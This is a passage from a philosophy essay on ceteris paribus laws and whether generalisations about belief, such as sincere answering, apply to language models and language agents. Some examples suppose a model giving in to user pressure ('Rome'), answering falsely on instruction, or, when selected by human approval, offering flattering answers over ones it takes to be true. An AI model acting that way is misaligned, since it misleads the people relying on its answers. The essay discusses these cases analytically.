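Some of this understanding carries over to language models. An instruction to play a character is much like a part in a play. But suppose a model says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the user objects three times, and the model then says "Rome". The model may be like a frightened witness who gives in, in which case the pressure is an interferer, or like someone who never had a firm view, in which case the answer counts against attributing the belief. The familiar examples support both readings, and no discipline has studied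 models for long enough to have a settled practice for choosing between them.

People's purposes also differ. An airline may not care that one user in ten thousand can talk its chatbot into giving false answers, whereas a security tester cares mainly about such cases. On Lange's account, the generalisation could be a law for the airline but not for the tester.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a worry that the account is circular, because philosophers usually explain claims about what would have happened by appealing to laws. Lange answers that facts about what would have happened are basic and don't need to be explained by laws. Either way, claims about what a language model would have done are unusually easy to check, because an investigator can often restore the same weights and context, change one sentence and run the model again.

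### Invariance under intervention

James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock developed a less demanding account. In Woodward (2000), *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, a generalisation can explain something if it would still hold under at least some interventions on the quantities it relates. To test whether Y depends on X, an intervention changes X in a way that affects Y only through X and is not correlated with Y's other causes. For example, a barometer's reading usually falls before a storm. If someone fixed the needle at a random position, storms would come and go as before, so the reading does not explain the storm.

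The minimum requirement for invariance is low. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a relation between X and Y counts as invariant if it holds for two different values of X, provided that an intervention produces one of them. Above this minimum, invariance comes in degrees.

Woodward's account is at its strongest in his example of a New Hampshire newspaper. Eric Veblen studied how the paper's coverage affected elections between 1960 and 1972, and found that a change from below-average to above-average coverage went with a 22 per cent increase in the vote for the paper's candidate. This generalisation is not a law, since it might fail for another newspaper, or for the same one if it began to support liberals. But if the paper could change how people voted by changing its coverage, then the coverage helps to explain the vote. The generalisation needs no completer, because exceptions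 outside the range where it holds do not matter.

In the sincere-answer generalisation, X is what the model believes about the tower and Y is what it answers. The generalisation is invariant if changing the belief from Paris to Rome would change the answer to match, in at least some range of conditions. Such an intervention is hard to carry out because the method used to change the belief may also affect the answer directly. Similarly, patients who know they are receiving a new drug may improve because they feel hopeful, rather than because of the drug's chemistry. A developer who trains a model on thousands of sentences placing the tower in Rome may have changed its belief, or may only have taught it to repeat the sentence. Experiments that alter a model's beliefs have to rule out the possibility that training changed the answer without changing the belief.

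Even a perfect intervention would not show that the sincere-answer generalisation is better than the perverse generalisation that a model which believes p denies p when asked. A model instructed to give false answers to geography questions denies that the tower is in Paris while it believes the tower is there, and denies that the tower is in Rome after an intervention has made it believe that instead. The perverse generalisation therefore also meets the minimum requirement.

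The two generalisations can then differ only in how widely they hold. Woodward's clearest comparisons are between a narrower range and a wider one that includes it. For instance, van der Waals's equation for gases holds wherever the ideal gas law does, and also in some conditions where intermolecular forces matter. But the sincere-answer generalisation holds when models are instructed to be truthful, and the perverse one holds when they are instructed to deceive, so neither range includes the other. For such cases, Woodward appeals to the changes that researchers in a given science treat as important. Economists want their principles of rational choice to hold when prices change, but accept that brain surgery may disrupt them. To apply this criterion, researchers studying language models would first have to decide how important instructions to deceive are.

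In *Why do the Laws Explain Why?*, Lange objects that minimal invariance is too weak to give a generalisation explanatory power. Coulomb's law gives the force between two electric charges at rest as QQ′/R², where Q and Q′ are the charges and R is the distance between them. Another generalisation could agree with Coulomb's law except for one combination of charges and distance, for which it predicts a vastly different force. If that combination never occurs, the altered generalisation is true, and it correctly answers nearly all the questions about what would have happened that Coulomb's law does. But Lange thinks that, at least in fundamental physics, it explains nothing, since charges conform to it only because they obey Coulomb's law.

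His other main example is a car whose acceleration on a dry, flat road depends on how far the driver presses the pedal. If she had pressed harder, the car would have accelerated by the amount the relation predicts, but this would not have been true with a different engine. Lange requires that a lawlike generalisation's invariance itself survive such changes, and that it not do so by a fluke.

Woodward had used almost the same example, taken from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, to support the opposite conclusion. He thought the position of the pedal does explain the car's speed, but only shallowly. The principles of engineering explain it better because they also hold for other engines and other roads.

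A language model is like the pedal in that the link between what it takes to be true and what it says depends on how its developers trained it to act as an assistant. With different training, the same model might respond to a question by writing five more questions, as if it were continuing a quiz. On Woodward's view, the model's belief can still explain its answer, as the pedal explains the speed. Lange allows a special science to ignore suppositions outside its interests, but a science of language models could hardly ignore training. By his standard, a lawlike generalisation about what models believe and say would have to hold across different ways of training them, or be explicitly limited to some of those ways.

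### Tendencies

John Stuart Mill thought that exceptions disappear once we state laws correctly. A rising balloon seems to be an exception to "All heavy bodies fall", but not to "All heavy bodies tend to fall". Gravity pulls the balloon down as it does a stone, but the balloon rises because the air pushes it up with more force.

Nancy Cartwright argued that scientific practice depends on such tendencies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she asked why scientists use what happens in ideal conditions to explain what happens elsewhere, and answered that a factor carries the same capacity from one situation to another. Andreas Hüttemann used this view to explain what hedged laws mean. On his account, a law is true if systems of the relevant kind have the disposition it ascribes to them, even if something stops them from showing it, so the law is strict and needs no hedge.

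Lipton (1999), in *All Else Being Equal*, sets out the advantages of treating hedged laws as descriptions of dispositions. Many hedged laws have no instances if they are read as descriptions of what happens. No planet moves in a perfect ellipse, for example, because other planets pull on it, so "ceteris paribus" cannot mean "mostly" here. If the law instead describes a force that acts on the planet all the time, it has many instances. Lipton points out that a disposition can be absent, present and showing itself, or present without showing itself. A description of visible behaviour leaves out the last possibility.

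He also argues that completing a hedged law would often turn it into a generalisation that is true only by accident, not a law. Even if God listed every circumstance in which nothing interferes, described purely in terms of events, the list would depend on such things as which way the wind happened to be blowing.

On this approach, the sincere-answer generalisation is that a subject who believes a proposition tends to affirm it when asked. A captured spy has this tendency even if she lies throughout her interrogation. A model instructed to answer falsely could have it too, so neither is an exception.

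Lipton then raises an objection on behalf of David Hume's followers, who think that laws only describe patterns of events. Calling a glass fragile means, roughly, that it would break if dropped. But that claim is true only other things being equal, since the glass might land on a cushion. So if we explain a tendency by saying when it shows itself, we need the hedge again. Similarly, a tendency to affirm what one believes seems to be a tendency to affirm it when asked under favourable conditions.

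Lipton thinks the objection has an answer, because people clearly mean something by "fragile" even though nobody can list all the conditions. He suggests that the word gets its meaning partly from clear examples and partly from the real property those examples share. People can use the word without fully understanding that property, just as they could talk about gold long before anyone knew its atomic number.

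This answer works better for glass than for the beliefs of language models. Our clear examples of sincere answers come from people, and the dispute about model belief is partly about whether the process that leads a model to say "Paris" is the same kind as the one behind those answers. More human examples will not settle that. Examples from models would help only if we already knew which of their answers were sincere.

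Earman and Roberts also asked how a tendency can explain what actually happens if it may not be the dominant one. The usual reply in physics is that there are rules for combining tendencies. Forces of 3 and 4 newtons at right angles combine into a force of 5 newtons, so each helps to explain the result even though the object moves in neither direction. But suppose a model has one tendency to affirm what it believes and another to agree with a user who insists on Rome. Nobody has a general rule for combining these, so the two tendencies could explain an answer of "Paris" or "Rome" equally well.

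Some accounts of this type keep the hedge in the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Bird thinks that only fundamental dispositions give rise to strict laws. Interference can stop other dispositions from manifesting, so their laws still hold only ceteris paribus. Kistler (2020), in *Laws, Exceptions and Dispositions*, instead keeps the laws strict and locates exceptions in the dispositions they give rise to, which may manifest in an unusual way or not at all.

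A tendency to answer sincerely is not fundamental. If believing something always comes with this tendency, the generalisation about sincere answers is strictly true on Hüttemann's approach. To test it, someone still has to specify how strong the tendency is and what can outweigh it.

### What normally happens

The condition "unless something interferes" does not specify how often interference occurs. "No tyre blows out, unless something interferes" sounds wrong as a law because people expect a hedged law to describe normal conditions. Schurz therefore interprets the hedged laws of biology, psychology and the social sciences as claims about what is normally true. In his view, "Birds can normally fly" implies that most birds can fly, which we can test by counting.

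This implication is controversial. The function of sperm cells, for instance, is to fertilise eggs, but almost none do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Millikan among those who deny that what is normal in biology must also be common.

Schurz defends the implication by appealing to evolution. Living things must stay within a limited range of states to survive, and they have mechanisms that compensate for disturbances, as shivering does for cold. These mechanisms sometimes fail, but a kind of organism that was outside its normal states most of the time would have died out. The argument is convincing for states on which survival depends, but weaker for functions that need to succeed only rarely, such as fertilisation by sperm cells.

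Schurz uses the same idea to distinguish normal conditions from ideal ones. Astronomers describe an ideal planet, which does not exist, by ignoring complications. Normal birds do exist, and they cannot be described that way, because their ability to fly depends on complicated bodies shaped by natural selection.

Training resembles selection in some ways. It changes a model's weights in many small steps, favouring those that improve its outputs. Developers then release the versions that do well and abandon others. Schurz's theory covers cultural as well as biological evolution, so it doesn't require genes. But models mostly lack self-regulation. A hen that stops eating will die, but a model that outputs that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome answers the next question with the same weights.

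However, Schurz also applies his account to the products of evolutionary systems. One of his examples is "Turning the ignition key normally turns on the engine of my car." The car does not need to regulate itself for this to be true, because its owner will repair or replace it if it keeps failing to start. Developers and customers similarly repair or replace language models that keep failing, so a model can have a normal state as a car does.

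People can correct only the failures they notice. A driver notices when a car fails to start, and many people notice when a model gets a fact about the Eiffel Tower wrong. On harder questions, they may prefer a confident or flattering answer to the one the model takes to be true. Selecting models by human approval gives us reason to expect that they normally give answers people approve of. It supports the generalisation about sincere answers only to the extent that people can recognise such answers and approve of them.

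Wolfgang Spohn defines normality by what a person expects. He assigns every possible situation a rank, which measures how firmly the person disbelieves that it will occur. Situations she doesn't disbelieve have rank 0, exceptions have rank 1, exceptions to those exceptions have rank 2, and so on. "Ceteris paribus, if A then B" is true on her ranking if B holds in all the lowest-ranked situations where A holds.

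Suppose an investigator ranks three situations in which a model believes that the tower is in Paris and someone asks about it:

| Rank | Situation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model has no special instructions | "Paris" |
| 1 | It has instructions to answer geography questions falsely | "Rome" |
| 2 | It has those instructions, and a later message cancels them | "Paris" |

On this ranking, the model normally affirms what it believes, normally doesn't if it has instructions to answer falsely, and normally does if a later message cancels those instructions. Fodor's simple account could not allow all three claims to be true together, but Spohn's makes such generalisations defeasible without making them contradict one another.

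Schurz's approach, which requires a high probability of B given A, leads to the same rules of inference. It also shows how uncertainty can build up over several steps. If a model affirms p in 95 per cent of cases, and draws the right conclusion in 95 per cent of those, it will do both in just over 90 per cent of cases. In general, the uncertainty of the conclusion can be as great as the sum of the premises' uncertainties. After twenty steps with 5 per cent uncertainty each, the probability of the conclusion could be zero.

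A weakness of Spohn's account here is that the ranks depend on whose expectations they represent. A tester who works mostly with models instructed to deceive may give that situation rank 0 and plain questions rank 1. For her, the perverse generalisation is then true. Schurz's probabilities are meant to be objective, so on his account she could count cases instead, but she would still need to know which cases to include.

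### A mixture of prompts

Suppose a model affirms p on 95 per cent of ordinary prompts and on 40 per cent of hostile ones, in which the user argues, threatens or tries to trick it into denying p. How often it affirms p overall depends on the share of prompts that are hostile.

| Ordinary prompts | Hostile prompts | Calculation | Affirms p overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 40% | 89.5% |
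| 10% | 90% | 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 40% | 45.5% |

The model affirms p on most prompts in the first mixture and on fewer than half in the second, though the model is the same. If s is the share of ordinary prompts, the overall rate of affirmation is 40 + 55s per cent, which exceeds 50 per cent when more than about 18 per cent of the prompts are ordinary.

The first mixture might come from a log of everyday use and the second from a security test. For a bird, evolutionary history helps determine which conditions are normal, because its ancestors had to survive in them. The closest equivalent for a model is the mixture of prompts its developers used to train and test it. They can change that mixture from one version to the next, and users may give the finished model quite different prompts.

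Reporting the two rates separately is better. If they stay at 95 and 40 per cent as the mixture changes, they are invariant in Woodward's sense, but the overall rate is not. An investigator could then specify in advance that "favourable conditions" means ordinary prompts, and test the sincere-answer generalisation on those.

She would still have to decide how to interpret the 40 per cent. The model might believe p but often give in to pressure, or it might have no firm view and repeat whatever the prompt suggests. Both explanations could produce the same rates, so she cannot tell from "mostly" whether the hostile prompts interfere with the expression of a belief or show that there isn't one.

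### Exceptions without interference

Some exceptions occur although nothing has interfered. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Minutis Rectis Laws*, illustrates this with an equation that ecologists use to predict how a population grows:

growth rate = rn(1 − n/K)

Here n is the size of the population, K is the largest population the habitat can support, and r is the growth rate per head when there is no competition for resources. If there are 200 deer in a forest that can support 1,000, and r is 0.5 a year, the equation predicts growth of 80 deer a year. A cull would make this prediction fail by interfering from outside. But it could also fail because the deer happened to be scattered in an unusual way, with too many competing for the same food or too far apart to breed. A population of 200 can be arranged in a great many ways, and a few of these lead to a decline.

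Fenton-Glynn calls generalisations with this second kind of exception *minutis rectis*, meaning that they hold when the details are right. His purest example is the second law of thermodynamics. It applies to isolated systems, so nothing can interfere from outside. Yet a few possible, though extremely improbable, arrangements of the molecules in a glass of hot water would make an ice cube grow instead of melting.

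These arrangements create a problem for Woodward and Hitchcock. If someone had put an ice cube in the water, one of them might have resulted, so it seems that we cannot say the ice would definitely have melted. Fenton-Glynn considers not counting any change that leads to such an arrangement as an intervention, but suspects that this would be ad hoc. He prefers to treat the generalisation as an approximation to a probabilistic one, on which the ice would very probably have melted.

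Generalisations about language models have exceptions of both kinds. An instruction to answer falsely is interference, but nothing interferes when random sampling picks "Rome" although "Paris" was far more likely. The same can happen without sampling. A neutral question about the Eiffel Tower can be worded in countless ways, and some harmless wording, or even an extra space, might lead the model to answer "Rome", much as an unlucky scattering of the deer leads to a decline.

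A hedged generalisation can state a probability even if no further condition would make the outcome certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of caesium-137, a radioactive isotope. About three quarters of its atoms decay within 60 years, so we might say that an atom normally decays in that time, but no hidden condition separates those atoms from the rest. A probabilistic sincere-answer generalisation can likewise say that a model which believes p will affirm it on, say, 95 per cent of neutral questions. An investigator then need not explain five failures to affirm p in a hundred, but she cannot explain away forty by the wording of each question.

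The 95 per cent has to be an average over possible wordings, which brings back the problem of the mixture. For the ice cube, physicists have a standard way to assign probabilities to arrangements of molecules, which treats equal volumes of the space of arrangements as equally likely. There is no such standard for wordings. An investigator who writes ten versions of a question and another who takes ten from real users may get different rates from the same model. Each has to say how she chose her wordings before anyone can use her rate to predict what the model will do.

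## Whether there are laws about belief

Most of the difficulties discussed so far arise in ecology and economics as much as in psychology. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that belief raises another, because of how people decide what someone believes.

Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), considers how to define believing that there is life on Mars without using any mental terms. We could start by saying that a man has this belief if he makes the sound "Yes" when he hears the sounds "Is there life on Mars?" But this shows that he has the belief only if he understands English, made the sound intentionally and meant it as an answer. Each condition we add brings in another mental term, and Davidson saw "system in the failures". Beliefs and desires lead to behaviour only by way of other beliefs and desires, and there is no limit to which of these can matter.

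The sincere-answer generalisation fits the pattern, since Kripke qualifies it in mental terms by requiring that the speaker understands the words, reflects and is sincere. An investigator can avoid mental terms by instead specifying ten wordings of the question and a temperature of zero. But if Davidson is right, her generalisation can then be only roughly true.

### Why Davidson denied strict laws

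According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson distinguished homonomic generalisations, which we can improve in their own vocabulary, from heteronomic ones, which we can make precise only by borrowing from another science. The ideal gas law is homonomic, because van der Waals corrected it with other terms from physics, for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. The belief–desire generalisation is heteronomic, because excluding exceptions such as brain haemorrhages requires mentioning the brain. Davidson thought that full precision requires a comprehensive closed system, and that only physics is one. Psychology is not closed, because physical events such as a blow to the head can change what someone believes.

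By this test geology has no strict laws either. Belief differs because of the part rationality plays in attributing it. Suppose a colleague says the meeting is at three, but at ten to three she puts on her coat and leaves the building. She may have decided to skip the meeting, she may believe it is across the road, or she may have been joking. We choose between these explanations by asking which makes most sense of everything else she says and does, and we may later change our minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* picks out two points in Davidson's argument: interpretation never ends, because we never have all the possible evidence, and one interpretation is better than another if it comes closer to an ideal of rationality.

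Physics has its own principles for assigning quantities. Nobody would accept measurements on which one rod is longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first. But these principles don't require the things being measured, such as electrons, to be rational.

Suppose a neuroscientist announces a strict law that anyone whose brain is in state N believes the meeting is at three. A scan shows that the colleague's brain was in state N, but everything she does over the next month makes more sense if she thought the meeting was at four. If we must go by the scan, we are no longer attributing beliefs by what makes sense of people, and Davidson would say that we have changed the subject. If her conduct can outweigh the scan, the law is not strict. So there are no strict laws linking brain states to beliefs. Laws that mention only mental states cannot be strict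 either, because physical events such as a blow to the head can change what someone believes.

Davidson admitted that nothing he could say about this amounted to a proof. His argument requires that considerations of rationality can always overrule other evidence about what someone believes, but people don't always attribute beliefs that way. We readily accept that a friend has a belief that fits badly with her others if we know how she acquired it. For example, her grandmother may have told her every winter that wet hair causes colds.

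Davidson still held that beliefs have effects. Perceptions, calculations and decisions, for example, were among the causes of the sinking of the *Bismarck*. He also assumed that causes and effects always fall under strict laws, and he reconciled the two claims by holding that each mental event is also a physical event. Whether a law applies to an event depends on how the event is described. A model's answer of "Paris" at temperature zero would be a similar case. The answer follows strictly from the weights and the context when it is described as arithmetic, but it may fall under no strict law when it is described as an expression of what the model believes. A belief could therefore cause an answer even if there were no laws about belief.

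### Hedged laws or no laws

Fodor accepted that psychological generalisations are heteronomic, but thought this was true of every science except basic physics. His example from geology is that a meandering river erodes its outside bank. The generalisation fails if the river dries up or freezes, or if someone builds a concrete wall along the bank, and geology has no term for concrete walls. Yet it explains why rivers have the shapes they do. Generalisations about belief likewise let people explain and predict what others do, so Fodor held that they must be "both hedged and informative", although he admitted that explaining how they can be both would be a long story.

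This answers the argument about vocabulary. It is also compatible with the argument about rationality, which excludes only strict laws. If later conduct can overturn an attribution based on a scan, a law connecting scan results to beliefs needs a hedge, and Fodor's laws already have one. The two philosophers disagree less about the facts than about whether a generalisation that nobody can make strict should be called a law. Fodor's account of the hedge, in terms of completers, has separate problems.

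Stephen Schiffer, whose objection had forced Fodor to revise that account, concluded in 1991 that psychology has no such laws and does not need them. "Ann went to the kitchen because she wanted coffee" is a claim about one person on one occasion. It implies that she would not have gone if she had not wanted coffee, and this can be true even if no law covers everyone who wants coffee.

Scientific practice gives Schiffer some support. The Brains blog's *The Myth of Psychological Laws* observes that psychologists seldom mention laws. The few they mention, such as the Weber–Fechner law relating the strength of a stimulus to the strength of the sensation, describe effects that need explaining. Psychologists usually explain an effect by dividing a capacity into simpler ones or describing a mechanism. For example, people forget a telephone number when someone interrupts them, and a psychologist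 might explain this by describing a short-term store that holds a few items and needs constant rehearsal.

Schiffer's position is easier to accept for explanation than for prediction. Suppose someone attributes a belief to a model because of what it said on Monday, then relies on that attribution on Friday with a different user. They need some general connection between the two occasions, not just a true account of what happened on Monday, though the connection need not be a law in Fodor's sense.

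### Platitudes and discoveries

Functionalism is the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. *The Science of Belief* (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2022) describes two versions, which disagree about where the generalisations that define belief come from. Commonsense functionalists think they are platitudes that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows. For example, if you see an elephant grazing in front of you, you will believe that an elephant is there and that you would be worse off if it fell on you. Psychofunctionalists think they are regularities that cognitive science has to discover. On their view, everyday talk about belief picks out something to investigate, much as people picked out gold by its colour and weight before chemists found out what it was.

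On the commonsense view, the belief–desire generalisation is close to being true by meaning. If someone never acted on her supposed wants and beliefs, we would say that she did not really have them, so she would not be a counterexample. This resembles Kemmerling's position and has the same drawback, that evidence can't confirm a truth of meaning. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, functionalists of this kind have tended to doubt that there can be a science of belief. Psychofunctionalists have been more optimistic, but they risk finding that some everyday term corresponds to nothing. For example, Porot and Mandelbaum say that hope has no place in the science if there turn out to be no psychological laws about it.

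A regularity still needs a ceteris paribus clause when it is called a discovery. Porot and Mandelbaum say that all the generalisations they discuss, and all those in the special sciences, contain such a clause. But experiments can now show the generalisation to be wrong.

They offer regularities about how people acquire, store and change beliefs:

- People accept a proposition automatically when they encounter it, and rejecting it takes a further effort. Psychologists call this the Spinozan model, and contrast it with a Cartesian one in which people first consider a proposition and then accept or reject it.
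- People keep beliefs in separate stores, or fragments. Each fragment is consistent, but they can contradict one another, and someone who has "P" in one and "if P then Q" in another may never conclude Q.
- People update most beliefs on the evidence, but protect those that are central to their picture of themselves. Committed believers in a conspiracy to kill President Kennedy can become more convinced after reading evidence on both sides.

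Much of the evidence for the Spinozan model comes from experiments on distraction. Participants read sentences such as "Corn is the second major export of Angola" and learn whether each is true or false. Some have to do another mental task at the same time. When tested later, the distracted participants tend to remember false sentences as true, but not the reverse. If distraction only weakened memory, both kinds of mistake should become more common. The Spinozan explanation is that everybody accepted every sentence at first, and the distracted participants had too little attention left to reject the false ones.

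A sceptic could reply that these people had merely lost the label "false", and that the finding is about guessing, since someone who remembers a sentence without its label will guess that it is true. Porot and Mandelbaum answer that the participants, as well as repeating the sentence, use it as a premise in later inferences and act on it, which is what beliefs are supposed to do. This answer relies on commonsense generalisations to decide that the discovered regularity is about belief, so the two versions of functionalism are less independent than they look.

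Another objection is that people are not so gullible, since advertising and propaganda often fail to persuade them. Porot and Mandelbaum reply that people usually go on to reject what they have accepted. This reply alone would make the regularity look empty, because any failure to believe could count as a rejection. But experimenters can make rejection harder by adding a distracting task, and they decide who gets the task before anyone answers. The ceteris paribus condition therefore refers to something they can control independently of the result.

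The finding also weakens Davidson's argument. "People who hear that p come to believe p" is a rough generalisation, and psychologists can improve it in their own vocabulary by adding "unless they have the attention to spare for rejecting it". The improved version is still not strict, but psychologists can clearly refine their generalisations further than Davidson's contrast suggests. They also attribute a poorly supported belief about Angolan corn to the participants, because they think they know the mechanism that produced it, rather than reinterpreting the participants to make them more rational.

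None of this establishes the belief–desire generalisation. If anything, fragmentation gives it more exceptions, because a person may have the relevant belief in a fragment that is not guiding her behaviour at the time.

### Soft laws

In 1990, Terence Horgan and John Tienson wrote about "soft laws", generalisations whose exceptions nobody can list in full, even at the psychological level. Some exceptions to the belief–desire generalisation, such as strokes, come from outside psychology. Others, such as Ann's dread of waking the baby, are psychological, and there is no end to these either.

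Horgan and Tienson used the idea against the theory that thinking consists of following rules that apply to representations, such as beliefs. Aizawa (1994) explains in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument* that their paradigm of a rule is an instruction in a computer program. Suppose Ann's mind ran on such instructions, each stating what to do given certain beliefs and desires. The complete program would settle what she does for every combination of beliefs and desires, so it would in effect list the exceptions. Only a hardware breakdown could then make her depart from the program.

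They thought a neural network could work differently. It consists of many simple units that send numbers to one another. Each unit follows an exact rule about those numbers, not about coffee or babies. The network can weigh many considerations at once without having an instruction for each combination. It might therefore have beliefs and mostly behave as the belief–desire generalisation predicts, even though no rule about beliefs determines what it does.

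Critics replied with what they called the syntactic argument, and Aizawa defends a version of it. Every unit follows a rule that a computer could apply. If we add an account of which patterns of activity represent which beliefs, there would seem to be a computable rule that leads from beliefs to beliefs after all.

This does not follow if several patterns represent the same belief. Suppose three patterns represent the belief that there is coffee in the kitchen. In otherwise identical conditions, Ann gets up if she has either of the first two patterns and stays where she is if she has the third. The rule for patterns has no exceptions, but the best rule for the belief is only that she usually gets up, and no further belief or desire explains why she sometimes doesn't.

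Language models are neural networks, and they may well be like this. Two wordings of a question about the Eiffel Tower produce different numbers inside the model, even if it takes the same thing to be true in both cases. However, the contrast with computer programs is weaker than Horgan and Tienson supposed. A program that simulates the weather follows exact rules about pressure and temperature, but "a red sky in the evening means a fine day tomorrow" may be true only for the most part in the simulated weather. The contrast depends on whether a system's rules are about its beliefs, and many ordinary programs have exact rules about something else.

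Horgan and Tienson also claimed that psychological laws differ in kind from physical ones. They held that only psychological laws contain this type of hedge, and that physicists apply their laws to an idealised world while psychological laws are about the actual one. *Horgan and Tienson on Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2000) argues that they did not make a persuasive case for either claim. Even if they were right, calling a generalisation a "soft law" would not settle how many exceptions it can have before it stops being a law. Their networks show how a system could produce soft regularities, but not that the belief–desire generalisation is one.

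### Whether decision theory supplies the law

Adding degrees of belief and desire can make the belief–desire generalisation more exact. Many of Rupert's exceptions, such as the person who hates the consequences of an action more than she likes the goal, arise because the simple version ignores how strongly people want things and how sure they are. Decision theory includes both. Each possible outcome has a utility, which measures how much the person wants it. For each action, the theory multiplies the utility of each outcome by how probable she thinks that outcome is, then adds up the results. She should choose the action with the highest total.

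Suppose that carrying an umbrella lowers someone's utility by 1 unit and getting wet lowers it by 5. If she thinks the chance of rain is 30 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 1.5, so she takes it. If she thinks the chance is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 0.5, so she leaves it. The second case is an exception to the simple generalisation about someone who wants to stay dry, but decision theory predicts it.

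Gauker (2005), in *The Belief-Desire Law*, argues that there is no belief-desire law. He notes that it is one of the few serious examples offered by philosophers who believe in psychological laws. He denies in particular that decision theory supports it.

A famous example from the economist Maurice Allais illustrates one obstacle. People choose first between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Option | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Chance of nothing |
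|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| C | 11% | 0 | 89% |
| D | 0 | 10% | 90% |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Let u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of one million and five million dollars, with the utility of nothing set at 0. Preferring A to B requires u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅, which simplifies to 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅. Preferring D to C requires 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁. No utilities satisfy both conditions, so these people are not maximising expected utility.

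A defender could say that getting nothing is worse in option B, because the person would know that she turned down a certain million. If "nothing" and "nothing, with regret" have separate utilities, the two choices are consistent. But if we may divide outcomes like this whenever a prediction fails, we can make any choice fit the theory, and the law is empty again. The alternative is to treat decision theory as an account of how people ought to choose. It would then explain what is wrong with some choices, but would not be a law about what people do.

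This shows that the exact version of the generalisation is false of many people, and that the rough version is true only because of a hedge that decision theory has not removed. Belief and desire can still be useful for prediction, since most everyday choices are nothing like Allais's, and someone who knows that Ann wants coffee can usually guess where she is going.

### Language agents and "largely true"

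Generalisations that are only roughly true may be enough for attributing beliefs. In 1987 Fodor proposed three marks of propositional attitudes, mental states such as belief and desire. They have contents that can be true or false, or that events can satisfy; they have causal powers; and the generalisations implicit in commonsense psychology are "largely true" of them.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini apply these marks to language agents. A language agent is a program built around a language model. It records its observations, goals and plans, often in ordinary sentences, and puts the relevant ones back into the model's context when it has to decide what to do. If its record contains "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", that sentence can be true or false, and it affects which tickets the agent buys. Someone might object that the sentence has meaning only for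 human readers, but the issue that matters here is how strictly to read "largely true" in the third mark.

Suppose a travel agent of this kind can book trips only to Paris or Rome. Its record lists the tower as being in one of the two cities, and each client wants either to see the tower or to avoid the crowds around it.

| Location in the record | What the client wants | What the generalisation predicts | Share of bookings |
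|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | To see the tower | Paris | 90% |
| Paris | To avoid it | Rome | 3⅓% |
| Rome | To see the tower | Rome | 3⅓% |
| Rome | To avoid it | Paris | 3⅓% |

A program that always books Paris, without consulting the record or the client, agrees with the belief–desire generalisation in the first and last rows, which make up just over 93 per cent of bookings. A program that books whichever city is in the record, whatever the client wants, agrees with it in the first and third rows, which make up the same share. Yet neither program combines a belief with a goal, and if the four cases were equally common, each would agree with the generalisation only half the time.

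So a high rate of success in everyday use is not enough. The generalisation also has to hold when someone changes either the record or the goal and leaves the other alone. Fodor's third mark requires only that the generalisations be largely true, and one that is true by accident meets that condition. To be a useful test, the mark has to require some of what makes a generalisation lawlike. Even if Gauker is right that there is no belief–desire law, it does not follow that the third mark fails, because a generalisation can hold across a wide range of beliefs and goals without being a law.

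Even success in all four rows would prove little, because a thermostat passes a similar test. It turns on the heating when the room is colder than the setting, whether someone changes the room's temperature or the setting. But it has only one goal, can be right or wrong about only one thing, draws no inferences and answers no questions, so most commonsense generalisations about belief do not apply to it. For these generalisations to be "largely true" of a system, then, many of them must hold, and they must hold in a wide range of cases. A language agent can satisfy far more of them than a thermostat, because it can use the same sentence in its record to book a train, correct a client and work out which currency to bring.

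The remaining question is how many failures to allow. The standard cannot be higher than people can meet, and Porot and Mandelbaum's evidence suggests that people often contradict themselves and keep beliefs they have good reason to reject. An agent may fail about as often but in different ways, for instance because the program did not retrieve the right sentence from its record. A commonsense functionalist can count the failures and ignore how they differ from people's. For a psychofunctionalist, the pattern of failures is part of the evidence about what kind of state belief is. But a psychofunctionalist who defined belief by the human pattern of failures would have to deny that an agent had beliefs even if it followed the commonsense generalisations more reliably than people do.

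## Belief as a pattern of dispositions with excuses

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel developed a theory on which some failures count fully against a belief, some partly and some not at all. On this theory, to believe something is to have enough of the dispositions that people associate with believing it. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way when a certain condition holds, such as salt's tendency to dissolve in water.

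Gilbert Ryle had described belief in a similar way in 1949. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tells others so, but also skates warily, shudders and imagines disasters. Schwitzgebel's own example is Joe, who believes there is beer in his fridge. Joe's dispositions are of several kinds:

- **Behavioural:** he will say there is beer in the fridge, go there if he wants one, and offer one to a thirsty guest.
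- **Cognitive:** he will draw conclusions from the belief, such as that there is beer in the house.
- **Experiential:** he will feel surprise if he opens the fridge and finds no beer.

Schwitzgebel calls the whole cluster a dispositional stereotype. Nobody could list everything in it, but people can extend it when they need to. Even if no one has ever wondered whether Ed's bowling ball is full of custard, we have a fair idea of how someone who believed this would act. People may disagree about marginal items, as they do about what a typical chair is like, while agreeing on the central ones.

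Someone with every disposition in the stereotype has the belief, and someone with none of them lacks it. Between these extremes, attributing the belief is more accurate when the person has more of the dispositions, and more of the central ones. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even a feeling of inner assent is not enough, because people sometimes assent to sentences they don't understand. Personality traits work the same way. Being hot-tempered is just being quick to get angry at small provocations, slow to cool down after a fight, and so on.

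How close the match has to be depends on why we are asking. A child studying for a test remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether they were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We might say she believes it if we want to predict her score in a quiz on dates, but not if we want to know how well she understands the event, even though her state of mind is the same in both cases.

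### Joe's excuses

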